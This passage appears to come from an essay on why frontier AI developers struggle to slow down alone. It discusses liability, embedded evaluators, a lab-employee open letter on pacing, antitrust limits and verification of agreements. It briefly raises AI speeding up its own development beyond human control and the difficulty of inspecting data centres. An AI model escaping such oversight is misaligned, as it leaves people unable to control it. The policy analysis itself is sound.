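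Liability makes a careless developer pay for more of the harm it causes. In a follow-up essay quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that AI companies should pay for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, and that new regulation should not weaken this duty. He adds that liability alone is not enough to ensure safety. Liability works best when a court can trace an accident to one company and that company can afford the damages. Published test results for named models would help insurers decide which developers to charge more.

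Reputation can make a rival imitate a safety practice instead of exploiting it. Amodei sees this effect with job candidates, and sometimes with customers and the media. No independent evidence shows how much business a developer gains this way.

If developers can see what each other does, one may also keep its safeguards for as long as its rival does. OpenAI agreed to match Anthropic's commitment to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and check its practices. These evaluators could make later promises easier to verify, although Mowshowitz reports that companies are not giving them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

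Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining shows that a developer will sometimes accept a disadvantage even when no binding rule requires it. The company may have thought that the danger was unusually high or that it would lose little business. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not, which makes its conduct hard to plan around.

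### Developers' requests for a common rule

Many employees of the leading developers describe their situation in the same terms as the example. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" was published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. According to Willison (2026), 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed it. Nolan (2026) reports that they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

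The open letter from frontier lab employees warns that AI may soon speed up its own development beyond people's ability to control it. It says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make a coordinated slowdown possible, but does not ask anyone to slow down now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording. OpenAI also endorsed the aim as a company, in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

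Signing required little of the companies, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagree among themselves. The letter is good evidence that many insiders think competition prevents them from slowing down, but weaker evidence that they would support a particular rule once they saw what they would have to give up.

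Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September. He had long hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, but he now argued that they must also slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each company admits permanent embedded evaluators.
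2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with other governments, including China's.

Anthropic promised to take the first step alone. Amodei thinks regulating all US frontier companies would be most effective, because it would also cover those that would not cooperate. Because laws take time, he wants voluntary standards in the meantime. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, repeats Anthropic's view that a pause by a single developer "would change who the front-runner is" but achieve little else.

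Critics suspect that the companies want protection from competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would crush newcomers and benefit Anthropic. It reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, which few start-ups could afford but is only about 1 per cent of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at its early 2026 rate. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

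A developer's self-interest does not settle whether a rule would be good. In the example, both developers gain from a common rule at p = 10% even though it excludes nobody. The details of a proposal are more informative, because an incumbent that mainly wanted to keep rivals out would favour fixed costs for every company and protection from lawsuits. But Amodei opposes weakening liability, and California's law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties.

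People with no share in the market have also called for coordination. The lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated efforts to pace development are "likely the only mechanisms" that can prevent a catastrophe.

### Developers outside a national mandate

A national rule does not apply to a developer that sells only abroad. Suppose the two developers in the example must both add the safeguard, and each then loses 15 in business to a third developer abroad. The rule now costs each of them 25, so they support it only if 120p > 25, or p exceeds about 21 per cent. The foreign developer's accidents could still harm the other two.

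Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the problem harder because users can remove the safeguards and no regulator can recall every copy. Axios reports that American companies and officials fear a unilateral slowdown would let China take the lead, partly because open-weight models are closing the gap. But Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier and that China is too far behind to threaten their lead. If that is right, the United States has some room to act, and an American mandate would cover most of the immediate risk, at least until others caught up.

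Amodei wants to preserve the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips, protecting models from theft and stopping rivals from training models on the outputs of American ones. These measures could buy time but also make an agreement less likely. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to exclude China from global AI governance. President Trump rejected a slowdown as well, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

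A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described by The New Indian Express, models a race between two players. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. This outcome ends if the follower comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more, but not if it merely has fewer chips. If so, the US could gain by showing China evidence of accidents, although Amodei's essay has only one sentence on that idea.

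*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, also suggests that a follower does not always cut corners. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, it does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

An agreement would also need verification. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Inspectors would need access inside the data centre, which governments may refuse for the same reason they want the technology.

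### Antitrust limits on voluntary agreements

Companies that agree among themselves to slow down risk breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements as illegal without weighing their benefits, including those that competitors make only to restrict output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could view a joint slowdown this way and would then be unlikely to accept safety as a defense.

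Holland & Knight expects a court to look more favourably on an agreement to invest jointly in safety research if the developers still set their own release dates. Existing statutes partially protect some joint research. Embedded evaluators need no agreement between competitors, and the White House accord calls for auditors and internal teams, not slower development. The promises that the law most readily allows therefore do little to remove the advantage of releasing first.

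Amodei acknowledges that stronger coordination might need government mediation or an antitrust waiver. A published national assessment could give developers a common reason to slow down without an agreement, but that would not be enough in the example, where each developer does better by not acting whatever the other does. A law that binds every developer avoids both problems, because the companies do not have to agree with each other or trust each other to comply.

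### Shifting resources when a threshold is crossed

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed a way to link an assessment directly to resources. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the government prepare for the automation of AI research by defining thresholds at which it is likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

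In the example, the size of the incentive would depend on the finding. A developer that acts alone pays 25 and reduces its own expected loss by 60p:

- at p = 10%, the incentive must exceed 25 − 6 = 19
- at p = 30%, it must exceed 25 − 18 = 7

An alarming finding would make it easier to change a developer's mind, but would not be enough on its own. Companies might also resist less if they could recover some of the lost revenue by using the freed computing power to serve customers.

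Two of the proposal's five criteria for policy concern competition. A policy should not systematically disadvantage cautious developers or countries, and it should not create a regulator that is easy to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Fist and colleagues are not certain that pacing's benefits outweigh its disadvantages, so they focus on preparations that would have few downsides if the danger never appeared.

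The plan requires a reliable measure of when a threshold has been crossed and a way to separate risky research from other work. Companies could relabel projects, as they could under a minimum safety budget. Amodei's follow-up essay and the Institute's proposal both depend on outsiders learning more about what happens inside the companies, so better access for evaluators would help both.

Fist and colleagues also want companies to publish their progress towards automating AI research. They consider the commercial and geopolitical risks manageable and the public interest in the information strong. The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues suggests caution, because such reports could show that two companies are nearly level just as a small lead becomes decisive. One solution would be to publish the dangers and the state of the whole field, but give the comparison between companies only to the government.
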